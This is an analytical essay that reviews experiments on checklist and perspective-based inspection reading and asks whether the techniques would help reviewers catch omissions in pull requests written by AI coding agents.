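# Whether inspection reading techniques transfer to reviewing agent-written pull requests

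## What reading techniques are and what they assume

A software inspection is an organised reading of a software document, such as a requirements specification or a piece of code, to find its defects before anyone builds on it. The practice goes back to work that Fagan published in 1976, and it is meant to save money, because a defect costs more to find and correct the longer it survives. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes the usual steps. An organiser plans the inspection, inspectors read the document and note possible defects, the team merges the notes and discards false alarms, often in a meeting, and the document's author corrects the remaining defects. The paper treats the search for defects as individual work because earlier studies had found that meetings add little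 to what people find alone, so much depends on how each inspector reads.

A reading technique is a set of steps a reviewer follows to find defects in a document, including things it leaves out. In the 1990s, software engineering researchers wrote and tested a family of these techniques, chiefly for finding mistakes that people had made in requirements documents. Reviewers now also read code that an AI agent wrote from an instruction of a sentence or two. Whether the techniques help with that code depends on what each one requires the reader to do, and on whether the conditions their designers could take for granted still hold.

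### The pull request and the agent behind it

Programmers keep a project's files and their history in a repository and develop changes on separate lines of work, called branches. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Colleagues can discuss the changes in the pull request before merging them. The reviewer mostly looks at the diff, which GitHub describes as the differences between the content of the two branches. It shows the lines that the change adds, removes or alters.

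A developer can get a pull request from GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, with little writing. The developer assigns the agent an issue (a written bug report or feature request) or types a prompt. GitHub explains that, when assigned an issue, the agent receives its title, description and existing comments, plus any extra instructions, but not comments added later. One example prompt reads, in full, "Create a pull request to implement a user friendly message for common errors". According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent then explores the code in a temporary environment, edits it and can run automated tests. A session lasts at most 59 minutes, and each task yields exactly one pull request. The agent updates the pull request's description and, when it finishes, adds the person who gave the task as a reviewer.

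The task prompt is the instruction or issue text the agent worked from. GitHub advises users to include complete acceptance criteria in it, and warns that code that appears valid may not reflect what the developer intended. The example prompt above has no acceptance criteria, and does not specify which errors are common, where their messages appear or whether the change needs tests.

### Who looks for what

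Laitenberger and colleagues report that most industrial inspections use either ad hoc or checklist-based reading. In ad hoc reading, the inspector has no instructions and relies on intuition and experience. In checklist-based reading, the inspector works through a list, mostly of yes/no questions, that is usually the same for every inspector.

Laitenberger and colleagues find four faults with checklists. The questions often come from defects already found in the same organisation or another, so inspectors don't look for kinds of defect that nobody has recorded. There are often too many questions, with little instruction on how to answer them. Inspectors need not write down their analysis, so nobody else can repeat it. Each inspector has to check everything in the document and may be overwhelmed by detail.

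Scenario-based reading is meant to address these complaints. Readers follow different procedures, each with a limited set of questions and detailed instructions for answering them. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) point out in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* that the word "scenario" can be confusing, because elsewhere in requirements work it means a story about someone using the system, while here it means the procedure a reader follows.

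The two versions that matter most are defect-based reading and perspective-based reading. In defect-based reading, each procedure targets one class of defect. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested it in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, using specifications written in a formal notation for event-driven control systems. Their three procedures covered data type consistency, safety properties, and ambiguous or missing information. Perspective-based reading divides the work by the people who will later use the document. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues had one reader take the perspective of a tester, another of a developer or designer, and a third of a user of the system.

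A defect-based reader knows what kind of fault to look for, while a perspective-based reader has a task to do with the document and finds faults when they get in the way of it.

| Technique | What guides the reader | How readers divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Own experience | No division |
| Checklist-based | A list of questions | Usually the same list for everyone |
| Defect-based | A procedure for one class of defect | One class each |
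| Perspective-based | A procedure built on one user's job | One standpoint each |

In practice, these rows overlap. Basili and colleagues compared their technique with the one NASA's developers already used, which had evolved over time around recurring concerns that the document's authors needed to clarify. Regnell and colleagues classify this as ad hoc reading, although a set of recurring concerns is partway to a checklist. "Better than ad hoc" can therefore mean better than no method or better than an established in-house practice, which is harder to beat.

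### Building something from the document

In scenario-based reading, as Basili and colleagues describe it, the reader first creates a model of the product and then answers questions by analysing that model. The model is an ordinary working document. The tester designs test cases, the developer draws up a high-level design, and the user's representative writes a user manual. Regnell and colleagues tied each standpoint to a particular modelling method. Their user readers wrote use cases, which describe what someone does with the system. Their designers used structured analysis, and their testers used equivalence partitioning, which groups inputs that the program should treat alike so that one test can stand for each group. For models of code, Laitenberger and colleagues mention a call graph (a map of which routines call which), a description of what a function does, and test cases.

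The exercise is meant to expose vague sentences, which a person can read and accept but cannot build much from. Suppose a specification for a cash machine includes the rule that the machine keeps the card after repeated wrong PINs. Someone writing a test for that rule needs to know how many wrong PINs, whether the count starts again the next day, and what appears on the screen, but finds none of this in the specification. The missing details are much harder to overlook when the reader needs them to write the test. The model also gives colleagues a record of what the reader examined.

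Basili and colleagues print the tester's procedure for requirements documents. For each requirement, the reader makes up one or more tests that would show whether an implementation satisfies it, using whatever test approach and criteria the reader normally uses. While doing so, the reader answers five questions, here in paraphrase:

1. Is there enough information to identify the thing under test and the criteria for testing it, and can I make up reasonable test cases from those criteria?
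2. Does some other requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Can I be sure that my test will give the right value, in the right units?
4. Could the person who implements this requirement reasonably understand it in another way, and would that change my test?
5. Does the requirement make sense, given what I know about the application and what the general description says?

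A reader answering question 1 would notice that the cash machine's number of attempts is unstated. Question 2 makes the reader compare distant parts of the document, which someone reading straight through has little reason to do. Question 4 targets ambiguity by making the reader imagine a builder who has only the text. A coding agent with a short task prompt is in a similar position, except that it also has the repository.

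The procedure has the reader work "for each requirement", however, so its steps are strongest at finding information missing from a written requirement. Only question 5, which draws on what the reader knows about the application, gives much chance of noticing a requirement that nobody wrote down, and that chance depends more on the reader's knowledge than on the procedure. Reading from the user's standpoint may do better here, since someone writing a manual for a cash machine will probably want a page on getting a receipt whether or not the specification mentions receipts.

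### Omissions, and why a diff hides them

An omission is a defect in which something required is missing, and wrong content is a defect in which something present is incorrect. The same prompt can produce both. Suppose an agent is asked for friendly error messages and writes one telling users to check their password when the server has timed out. That message is wrong content, and the incorrect line is in the diff. Suppose the agent also rewrites the messages on the login page but leaves the payment page showing a raw error code. The payment page is an omission, and it does not appear in the diff because the agent did not touch that file.

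Diffs show some unchanged code around each change, by default three lines according to Git's *diff-context-options* (2025). That is enough to place a change but seldom enough to judge what else should have changed. A reviewer can ask for more lines or open the whole file, but must first suspect a problem. Diffs display removed lines as plainly as added ones, so a reviewer can see that an agent has deleted a safety check, but not that it never wrote one the task called for.

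Omissions can also occur within the code that the diff displays. A new function may lack any handling for an empty input even though every line in it is correct, and the reviewer must supply the missing code from memory or expectation. People seem to be bad at this even when they aren't reading a diff. Fry and Weimer (2010), in *A human study of fault localization accuracy*, found that people were more than five times as accurate at locating an extra statement in a program as at locating a missing one. Participants looked for faults in example code from Java textbooks, which is a fairly different task from reviewing a colleague's or an agent's change. But the result suggests that showing reviewers more code would solve only part of the problem. They also need an idea of what ought to be there, and building a model is one way to get it.

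### Three assumptions

The techniques grew up under conditions that an agent-written pull request may not meet.

**There is a written document to read or compare against.** In a requirements inspection, inspectors examine the requirements document itself and have no earlier specification to check it against. According to Laitenberger and colleagues, this is why such inspections often involve more inspectors than others. In a code inspection, the reader can normally compare the code with a specification. An agent-written change is also code, but the text describing what it should do may be a single sentence. A tester's procedure that goes through the requirements one by one would then have only one to cover. The reviewer would have to work out what should have been written, much as a requirements inspector does, and also read the code.

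**The procedures assume that people make mistakes in a known pattern.** Defect-based reading depends on this most, since its procedures start from classes of defect, but checklists depend on it too. Basili and colleagues allow the questions in a scenario to depend on an organisation's problem history, and the defects they deliberately planted in their NASA specifications were errors common in that environment. Perspective-based reading should depend on the assumption less, because it starts from what a tester or a user has to do, and a tester has to write tests whoever made the mistakes. Its questions still draw on some experience, and the one about correct units probably came from a serious past mistake. If agents leave out different things than human authors do, a reviewer using procedures based on human mistakes may look carefully in the wrong places.

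**Several readers take distinct roles and have enough time for them.** Basili and colleagues' hypothesis is about team coverage, the share of known defects that at least one member of the team reports. They did not claim that one perspective covers a document. Each reader can take a narrow view because others take the remaining views. Regnell and colleagues point out that if the perspectives turn up the same defects, the technique is not working as intended. Their own experiment found no significant difference between the perspectives. The NASA developers read specifications of 16 to 27 pages in an experiment that planned for two days of their time.

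The agent's workflow, by contrast, has one reviewer by default, the person who set the task. Nobody knows better what the prompt was meant to achieve, but someone who forgot to mention the payment page in the prompt may well forget it again when reading the diff. A team can add reviewers, but each of them then has to build a model, even though the change may have taken the agent less than an hour.

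### What would count as transfer

A technique transfers if reviewers of agent-written pull requests find more omissions with it than with their usual way of reading, either per reviewer or per hour. The baseline has to be their usual practice, as it was at NASA. If a team normally works from a good checklist, showing that the technique outperforms reading without instructions would be weak evidence that it transfers.

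Regnell and colleagues keep the two measures apart. Effectiveness, or the detection rate, is the share of existing defects that a reviewer finds. Efficiency is the number of defects found per unit of time. The two can move in opposite directions, and in one student experiment that they summarise, perspective-based readers had a higher detection rate than ad hoc readers and lower productivity. Model-building makes this likely, since writing test cases takes longer than scrolling. Laitenberger and colleagues state the condition under which the extra effort pays for itself. If *D* is the number of distinct defects found by a pair of inspectors and *E* the total effort the two spend on finding them, the new technique finds defects more cheaply than the old one when

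*D*(new) / *D*(old) > *E*(new) / *E*(old).

The number of defects found has to grow by a larger factor than the effort. The same test applies to a single reviewer looking for omissions. Suppose a pull request has eight known omissions. A reviewer reading as usual finds two of them in half an hour, and a comparable reviewer using a tester's procedure finds three in an hour. The detection rate rises from 25% to 37.5%, but the yield falls from four omissions an hour to three. Defects found grow by a factor of 1.5 and effort by a factor of 2, so the inequality fails.

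By the definition above, this still counts as transfer on one measure but not the other. The right measure depends on the change. For a change to code that handles payments, a team might accept an extra half hour of review to catch one more omission. For a reviewer with a dozen small agent-written changes waiting, the hourly figure matters, and the procedure would not be worth the extra time.

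## How well the techniques worked on requirements documents

Regnell and colleagues summarise nine experiments from the 1990s on scenario-based reading of requirements documents. Five found a higher detection rate with scenarios than with ad hoc or checklist-based reading. Two found no gain, one found a gain on one document but not the other, and one compared two versions of perspective-based reading with each other. The disagreement is about both how much the techniques help and why.

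### Procedures aimed at one class of defect

Porter and colleagues began the experiments on defect-based reading with 48 computer science graduate students in teams of three. Each team inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant and one for a car's cruise control. Team members had two hours alone with each document and then met to pool their findings. The researchers counted the faults already in the documents, 42 in the first and 26 in the second, and planted none.

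Every reader received a classification of faults, and the ad hoc readers received nothing else. Checklist readers also had a list of detailed questions based on the classification, and each scenario reader had a procedure for working through part of that list. Porter and colleagues estimated that a scenario team's three procedures together addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered.

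The scenario teams still found more faults. Porter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The table gives the average share of known faults that a team reported, for the students and for the professionals.

| Readers and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
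| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Basili and colleagues report that the students improved by about 35%. Porter and colleagues report that, with both documents pooled, student teams found 51% of the faults with scenarios and 35% with the other two methods, a relative gain of about 45%. Professional teams found 38% with scenarios and 21% without them. The professional figures come from six teams and 12 inspections, only four of which used scenarios. Teams found between 27% and 55% of the faults in those four inspections and between 12% and 29% in the other eight.

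Checklists did no better than ad hoc reading among the students and did worse among the professionals. So a team's existing checklist reviews may be easier to improve on than they look.

Regnell and colleagues report that scenario readers in the student experiment found more of the faults their procedure targeted, and about as many of the other faults as everyone else. This makes the experiment's result more convincing, because readers who were simply keener or more able would probably have found more faults of every kind.

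Other researchers repeated the experiment with the same two documents and mostly failed to get the same result. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) reported no evidence that scenarios improved performance. According to Regnell and colleagues, the 30 students in that experiment did not even find more of the faults the scenarios targeted. An experiment with 50 students at Strathclyde found that scenarios outperformed checklists only on the cruise control document, and one with 24 students at Linköping found no advantage.

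Hayes combined these five experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis and concluded that their effects differed too much to be estimates of one common effect. The two successful experiments were the most alike. Their readers knew the formal notation better than readers in the other three, and they lived in the United States, where more cars had cruise control than in Europe. As Regnell and colleagues say, the data can't show whether either difference matters. Porter and Votta ran both successful experiments, so their skill in teaching the method may also explain the results. Fusaro and colleagues mention that differences in culture and skills made the original materials hard to use in their setting.

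### The NASA experiment

Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading on developers of flight dynamics software at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Twelve volunteers took part in a pilot in November 1994, and 14 others in a second run in June 1995. Each developer first read two documents with their usual technique. Two days later, each learned one of three perspectives (designer, tester or user) and used it to read two more.

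Two of the four documents were generic. One described a cash machine and had 29 seeded defects, and the other described a parking garage and had 27. Experimenters plant seeded defects so that they can count how many the readers miss. The other two documents came from NASA's own field and had 15 seeded defects each. Half the developers read the cash machine document in their usual way and the parking garage document from a perspective, and the other half did the reverse. The NASA documents followed the same pattern, so every document had both kinds of reader and nobody read a document twice. Two people graded each review without knowing which technique the reader had used.

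In response to the pilot, Basili and colleagues shortened the NASA documents, added practice before each one, and moved the readers from their own desks to a classroom. They also made sure the general description in each document was entirely correct, so that readers could judge the detailed requirements against it. Someone reviewing an agent's pull request with only a one-sentence prompt as a guide has no such description.

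Basili and colleagues simulated the teams in this experiment. They combined the defect lists of three people, one from each perspective, and counted a defect as found if any of the three had reported it. They did this for every possible team and averaged the results, then did the same for teams of three people reading in their usual way. The simulated teams held no meetings, but this probably made little difference. At meetings, the professionals in Porter and colleagues' experiment found a further 5.0% of the faults on average and dropped 6.7% that someone had already found.

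| Run and documents | Team coverage, usual | Team coverage, perspectives | p | Individual rate, usual | Individual rate, perspectives | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, generic | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 | 20.6% | 24.9% | 0.21 |
| Pilot, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.43 | 13.6% | 13.4% | 0.96 |
| 1995, generic | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 | 24.6% | 32.1% | 0.002 |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 | 47.2% | 51.2% | 0.48 |

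A p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the technique made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Ordinary tests don't work for the team figures because each developer belongs to many of the possible teams, so Basili and colleagues used a permutation test, which compares the real grouping of the developers with every other possible grouping.

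In the pilot, one group of six read document A in the usual way and document B from a perspective, and the other six did the opposite. The advantage of perspective-based teams over the two documents is

(perspective score on A − usual score on A) + (perspective score on B − usual score on B).

The researchers then swapped developers between the groups on paper, counting some usual readings as perspective-based and vice versa. They calculated the technique's advantage for each of the 924 ways to divide 12 people into two groups of six, and ranked the divisions from largest advantage to smallest. If the technique had no effect, the real division would be equally likely to take any rank. On the pilot's generic documents it ranked 61st, which gives a p-value of 61/924, or 0.066. On the generic documents in 1995 it ranked second out of 3,003.

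That second-place ranking corresponds to a gain of 14 percentage points, or about four more defects per team in a document with 27 or 29. On the NASA documents in 1995, the gain was six points, or less than one defect out of 15. Other changes mattered far more there. Teams using the *usual* technique found 30% of the defects in the pilot and 79% in 1995, when different developers read shorter documents with more practice and in a quieter place.

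In 1995, individual readers improved significantly only on the generic documents, where they found about two more defects on average. Basili and colleagues had not expected individuals to improve, because they designed the technique to help teams.

### Practice, tiredness and old habits

Every developer used the usual technique first and the perspective-based one second, so practice at finding seeded defects may have improved their second reading regardless of technique. Measuring this effect would have required a control group that used the usual technique both times. Basili and colleagues decided against one because they had few volunteers and because its members would have received no training in return for their time. They gave developers no feedback on performance between readings, and they argue that the two generic documents are too different for much to carry over. Still, they list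 a learning effect among the weaknesses of their design.

The permutation test cannot rule out a practice effect. If practice alone had raised everyone's scores on Wednesday, the second day, the real grouping would still have ranked near the top, because it is the only one in which every perspective score comes from that day. The p-value of 0.0007 is strong evidence that scores were higher on the second day, but not that the perspectives caused the rise.

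The timetable may have added to the gain on generic documents. On Monday, developers read a NASA document first and a generic one second, when they were likely to be more tired. The order changed on the second day. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness would therefore exaggerate the improvement on generic documents and reduce it on NASA documents. They find this plausible given the results, and the generic documents showed the larger gains in both runs.

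Two other features of the experiment probably hid some of the benefit. In 1995 the researchers assigned perspectives at random, so a developer who had never worked as a tester might have had to read as one. Some developers also didn't follow the procedure. One with more experience said, "I reverted to what I normally do." Several developers were tempted to go back to their usual technique on the NASA documents, where their habits were long-standing. Less experienced developers seemed to keep to the procedure more closely, and one of them said having a single perspective helped focus the questions.

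Basili and colleagues had these comments but no measure of how closely each person followed the steps. The small gain on NASA documents could mean that the technique adds little for people who know the field, or that they stopped using it. The difference matters for code review because the person reviewing an agent's change often knows the project well and has read hundreds of diffs in their own way.

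Regnell and colleagues summarise later student experiments that bear on both explanations. In Shull's 1998 experiment with 66 students, those with little or medium experience found significantly more defects with perspective-based reading than with ad hoc reading, while the most experienced did not. That fits the comments from NASA, although Basili and colleagues found only weak correlations between years in a role and performance when reading from that role's perspective. In an experiment with 48 students in Trondheim, Sørumgård compared the original instructions with a more detailed version. Students with the detailed version spent longer on the document, reported fewer possible defects and did not have a significantly higher detection rate, so adding detail to the instructions apparently does not stop readers from drifting away from them.

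### Repeating it with students

Some of the later experiments support the NASA result on generic documents. Regnell and colleagues report that students at Kaiserslautern (25 in one run and 26 in another) had significantly higher detection rates with perspectives than with ad hoc reading, both individually and in simulated teams. Shull also found a significant individual gain. Each of these experiments had an author from the NASA group, so they are less independent than they appear, although people who know a technique well may also teach it better.

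*Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) reports two Brazilian experiments that compared perspective-based reading with a checklist. At each of two universities, 18 undergraduates read the cash machine and parking garage documents in English. As at NASA, everyone used the comparison technique first and the perspective second, so practice would again have favoured the perspectives. Even so, the team results were not significant (permutation test, p = 0.33 and 0.14). Individual detection rates rose from 11.4% to 13.3% at the first university and from 12.1% to 14.3% at the second, but neither rise was significant. With the two groups combined, the p-value was 0.14.

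The document had a clearer effect on the results than the technique did. Students found about 10% of the defects in the cash machine document and 15% of those in the parking garage document, and the difference was significant in both experiments. About a third of the known defects in each document were missed by all 18 students at each university, whichever technique they used.

The combined Brazilian data show a significant gain in speed, from 3.0 to 3.9 defects an hour. The students had an hour and 45 minutes for each document, and most finished early. Shull, however, found that perspective-based readers were less productive than ad hoc readers. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that building a model makes finding defects either faster or slower.

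*PBR vs. checklist* (2006) reported a more favourable result. In this replication, several teams inspected the same document and held meetings, and perspective-based reading was significantly more effective than a checklist. Meetings helped the checklist teams much more, both in finding new defects and in discarding false ones.

On generic documents, individual readers using a perspective found 21% more defects than with the usual technique in the NASA pilot, and 30% more in the 1995 run. In the combined Brazilian data, they found 18% more than with a checklist. Only the 1995 gain was significant on its own, and all three may partly reflect practice. The gains are moderate and start from a low base, since even in the best of the three groups the average reader missed about two-thirds of the defects. The effect on generic documents is fairly consistent in direction but uncertain in size, and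 there is little sign that individual readers benefited on documents from their own field.

That last result seems to conflict with the proposed explanation for the failed experiments on defect-based reading. In those experiments, scenarios seemed to work best for readers who knew the notation and the product, while at NASA, perspectives seemed to work best on documents from outside the readers' field. Both could be true if readers need enough knowledge to carry out the procedure but not so much that they follow their own routine instead, though nobody designed these experiments to test that.

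### Do the perspectives find different defects?

Perspective-based reading could help a team in two ways. Building a model might make each person read more carefully and find more defects, or the team might find more in total because its members find different defects. A lone reviewer can benefit only from the first.

A rough calculation separates the two for the generic documents in 1995. If three people read independently, each with detection rate *r*, and every defect is equally easy to find, the team covers

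1 − (1 − *r*)³

of the defects. The individual rates at NASA give 57% for usual readers and 69% for perspective-based readers. Actual coverage was lower, at 48% and 62%, because people tend to find the same easy defects. If the perspective-based teams had fallen short of the formula in the same proportion as the usual teams, they would have covered 58%. By this estimate, about ten of the 14 points came from individuals finding more and only four or five from their finding different things.

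Regnell and colleagues examined the second mechanism directly. They had 30 master's students in Lund read the cash machine or parking garage document, ten from each perspective. The perspectives did not differ significantly in detection rate (p = 0.46) or in defects found per hour (p = 0.49). They also did not differ significantly in which defects readers found (p = 0.91 for the parking garage and 0.65 for the cash machine). Of the 24 parking garage defects that anyone found, ten were found by readers from all three perspectives and only three by readers from just one.

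They also list which of the parking garage document's 30 defects each of its 15 readers found, which allows a comparison they didn't make. Teams of three with one reader from each perspective would have found 14.3 defects on average, taken over every possible team. Teams of three readers who share a perspective would also have averaged 14.3, so mixing perspectives didn't improve average coverage in this small group.

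The data for the cash machine document are less trustworthy. One of the paper's appendices lists 13 defects for a user-perspective reader, the most of any of the 30 students. The appendix that shows who found which defect lists none for the same reader. The overlap analysis for that document therefore seems to omit that reader's findings.

Regnell and colleagues also ran a simulation to check whether 30 readers were enough. They assumed that each perspective had a better chance of finding one third of the defects than of finding the rest. The difference between the two chances had to be about 0.2 to 0.3 before their test would detect it. They call such differences relatively small, but the average detection rate in their experiment was only 0.25. A team leader would want to know if testers had a 35% chance of finding one kind of defect and a 20% chance of finding the others, but this experiment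 could easily have missed that difference.

*PBR vs. checklist* reports that members of perspective-based teams overlapped less in what they found than members of checklist teams. But at Kaiserslautern, reviewers using different perspectives did not differ significantly in their detection rates for any of five classes of defect. These results are compatible, because three reviewers who each build something may notice different defects even if no perspective has its own type of defect.

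Basili and colleagues saw more overlap between perspectives on NASA documents than on generic ones. In 1995, 23 defects were found in the cash machine document, five of them by readers from all three perspectives. In one of the NASA documents, the figure was eight of 15. They suggest that fitting the perspectives more closely to NASA's documents would have produced better results. These counts need careful interpretation because overlap grows with the number of readers. For the cash machine document, Fabbri and colleagues ran two experiments with three readers per perspective in each. They counted two defects common to all three perspectives in one experiment, six in the other, and ten when they combined the two.

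### Omissions

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about omissions. Basili and colleagues report no separate count of them. Porter and colleagues classify omissions separately from other faults, but their scenario for missing functionality also covered ambiguous functionality, and their team detection rates combine all faults.

Fabbri and colleagues do count omissions separately. Their expanded lists of known defects included 26 omissions, 14 in the cash machine document and 12 in the parking garage one. Each document was read 18 times with each technique over the two experiments, so readers had 468 chances to find an omission with each technique and 774 chances to find some other defect. Adding up their counts gives these totals.

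| Type of defect | Found with checklist | Found with perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 34 of 468 (7.3%) | 57 of 468 (12.2%) |
| All other defects | 109 of 774 (14.1%) | 113 of 774 (14.6%) |

Perspective-based reading did better in these experiments almost entirely because its readers found more omissions. Checklist readers were about half as likely to find a given omission as a given defect of another kind, and perspective-based reading removed most of that difference. The advantage appeared on both documents at both universities. One would expect an advantage on omissions if building a model exposes missing information.

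Fabbri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two techniques seem equally suitable for finding omissions. That is right if one counts *different* omissions, since the checklist readers and the perspective-based readers each found 15 of the 26 as a group over the two experiments. The perspectives made each person more likely to notice an omission, but did not increase the number of different omissions found overall. The improvement for individual readers is a small benefit to a large inspection team, but it could be a substantial one for a pull request with one reviewer, because nobody else will catch what that person misses.

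The evidence is still thin. Fabbri and colleagues did not test the difference in omissions for statistical significance, and every student used the checklist first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Of the 57 omissions found with perspectives, 40 were in the parking garage document. Even at a detection rate of 12%, a typical reader missed about seven out of eight omissions.

The counts also bear on which perspective a single reviewer should take. Basili and colleagues suggested that a team expecting many omissions might add more readers taking the user's perspective, if that perspective proved best at exposing them. In the Brazilian experiments, designers made 20 of the 57 finds, testers 19 and users 18.

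## How well they worked on code and code changes

Code inspectors normally have a specification to check against, so a missing function should be easier to notice than a missing requirement. In the largest test of perspective-based reading on code, Laitenberger and colleagues ran the same experiment three times in 1998 at Bosch Telecom, a German maker of telecommunications equipment, with 60 professional developers in all.

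### Pairs of readers at Bosch Telecom

The developers read modules of 375 to 915 lines of C code from working products. Each module's author or another experienced developer had seeded it with defects typical of those that testing finds. Readers also received the specification, which the researchers treated as correct. The readers worked alone and later met in pairs.

With perspective-based reading, one member of each pair was a code analyst, who checked that the code implemented the right functions. The analyst drew a call graph, started with the functions that call no others, and worked out what each one did. This meant interpreting a few assignments at a time, then combining them with the surrounding conditions and loops until the purpose of the whole function was clear. The analyst wrote a description of each function and compared it with the specification and the comments in the code.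 One of the analyst's five questions was whether the code omitted any operations in the specification.

The other member was a tester. Testers also drew a call graph, but then made up test cases to cover every branch and loop. They worked through the code in their heads with those inputs and compared the results with the specification.

With checklist-based reading, both members had the same 27 questions about data, computation, comparisons, control flow, interfaces and memory. One question was whether array indices stay within their bounds.

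Every developer used both techniques, on different modules. Half the groups used the checklist first and half used the perspectives first, so practice did not consistently favour the perspectives, as it may have at NASA. Laitenberger and colleagues report the gains in standard deviations. The approximate percentage points and minutes in this table are those gains multiplied by the standard deviations they list.

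| Run | Gain in team coverage with perspectives | p | Reading time per person, checklist | Reading time per person, perspectives | Time saved per defect, including meeting | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 points | 0.007 | 115 min | 146 min | 18 min | 0.05 |
| Second | 9 points | 0.10 | 119 min | 133 min | 24 min | 0.02 |
| Third | 15 points | 0.02 | 168 min | 151 min | 7 min | 0.11 |

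On average, pairs found 58% to 78% of the known defects, depending on the run and the technique. Each module had 8 to 16 known defects, so the perspectives helped a pair find one or two more.

The combined evidence from the three runs is weaker than reported, though still good. Laitenberger and colleagues combine the p-values with Fisher's method and report 0.000016 for team coverage and 0.00012 for overall cost per defect. Those values match a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, but the paper's own formula gives six for three studies. With six, the p-values are about 0.001 and 0.006.

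It is less clear that building a model caused the gain. The checklist had no category for functions missing from the code, while the analyst had a question about them. Adding that question to the checklist might have closed part of the gap, but the researchers don't report omissions separately, so it's not possible to tell from their results. They also didn't compare either technique with the developers' usual practice of checking informally at their own desks.

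The researchers examined the call graphs and test cases that the developers handed in and found that they had followed the procedures, a check that the NASA experiment lacked. But 34 of the 60 developers said the checklist was the easiest technique to use, and only 11 chose the perspectives. Reviewers who don't have to hand in their call graphs may well go back to an easier technique. Reading a module from a perspective also took more than two hours on average, over twice the time limit for a session of GitHub's coding agent.

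### What helps a pair may not help one reader

Laitenberger and colleagues also worked out mathematically when two perspectives should beat two checklists. Suppose a checklist reader has the same chance *P* of finding any defect. Two such readers working independently cover

2*P* − *P*²

of the defects. A perspective-based reader has a higher chance *H* of finding the defects that the perspective targets, and a lower chance *L* of finding the rest. If every defect is a target of exactly one of the two perspectives, the pair covers

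*H* + *L* − *HL*.

The table compares a checklist with *P* = 50% to three settings from the paper's simulations. The last column is an additional calculation for one reader, assuming each perspective targets half the defects.

| Technique | Pair covers | Both readers find | One reader finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, *P* = 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Perspectives, *H* = 80%, *L* = 46% | 89% | 37% | 63% |
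| Perspectives, *H* = 80%, *L* = 12% | 82% | 10% | 46% |
| Perspectives, *H* = 60%, *L* = 10% | 64% | 6% | 35% |

The perspectives with the least overlap do worst, and those with the most do best. Low overlap is therefore a poor sign of a good technique, although Regnell and colleagues, among others, had treated it as the goal.

When *H* is 80% and *L* is 12%, perspectives help a pair but slightly hurt a single reader. They could also hurt someone reviewing an agent's pull request alone, if focusing on one kind of defect leaves too little attention for the others. The Bosch results can't rule this out, because the paper gives detection figures only for pairs.

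### Two experiments on design documents

Experiments on design documents gave conflicting results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999) had 18 practitioners read designs for a web quiz and a shop's sales system. The designs were mostly diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for showing a program's parts and how they interact. Readers worked in teams of three, as designer, tester and implementer, and could compare the design with an earlier analysis of what the system should do.

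Teams found 58% of the defects on average with perspective-based reading, and the same teams found 43% with a checklist (permutation test, p = 0.03). Perspective-based reading also took less time per defect, 56 minutes against 132, counting both reading and meetings. The groups used the techniques in opposite orders, so practice probably doesn't explain the difference. But there were only six teams, and none of the participants had taken part in an inspection before, so they had no established inspection habits that could interfere with either technique.

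In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues at Osaka University gave UML designs to 59 third-year students, who each used only one of the two techniques. The average individual detection rates were similar, at 69% with perspectives and 70% with a checklist. Perspective-based readers spent less time on the task (51 minutes against 63) but more time per defect (10.2 minutes against 6.2).

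Those figures are consistent only if the two percentages have different denominators. Checklist readers received all the diagrams, while perspective-based readers received only the ones relevant to their role. At 10.2 minutes per defect, a perspective-based reader found about five of the 15 seeded defects, or roughly a third, so the 69% must be a share of the defects in the diagrams that the reader received. A checklist reader found ten or eleven of the 15.

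This also helps explain why checklist teams did better. The researchers simulated teams of three and compared groups of these teams in every possible combination. Checklist teams had higher coverage in about 98% of the comparisons for one system and nearly all for the other. Seven of the 15 defects were in types of diagram that only one perspective covered, so a perspective-based team had one chance to find each of them, while a checklist team had three.

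The week before, every student had also drawn diagrams of the same system from its requirements. The checklist readers had therefore already built a model of the system, which is the step perspective-based reading is meant to add, so the experiment is a poor test of model-building. It does suggest a risk in dividing up the material, because a reviewer who reads only the files that seem relevant to one perspective may review those files well but miss most of the defects.

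### Defects whose evidence is in several places

Suppose an agent changes a function so that it returns an empty list instead of an error when a server is down. Code in another file still shows the user a message only if it receives the error. Each piece of code looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer can find the defect only by considering them together. Researchers call this a delocalised defect.

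Finding delocalised defects puts a load on working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 experiment by Baum and colleagues that linked greater working memory capacity to finding more of these defects. Finding omissions in untouched files probably makes similar demands, because the reviewer has to remember both the request and the parts of the project that the diff leaves out.

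A written model could reduce how much the reader has to remember. For example, a call graph like those at Bosch shows which functions depend on the one that changed. Model-building could therefore plausibly help with code, but the Bosch researchers did not measure memory or delocalised defects.

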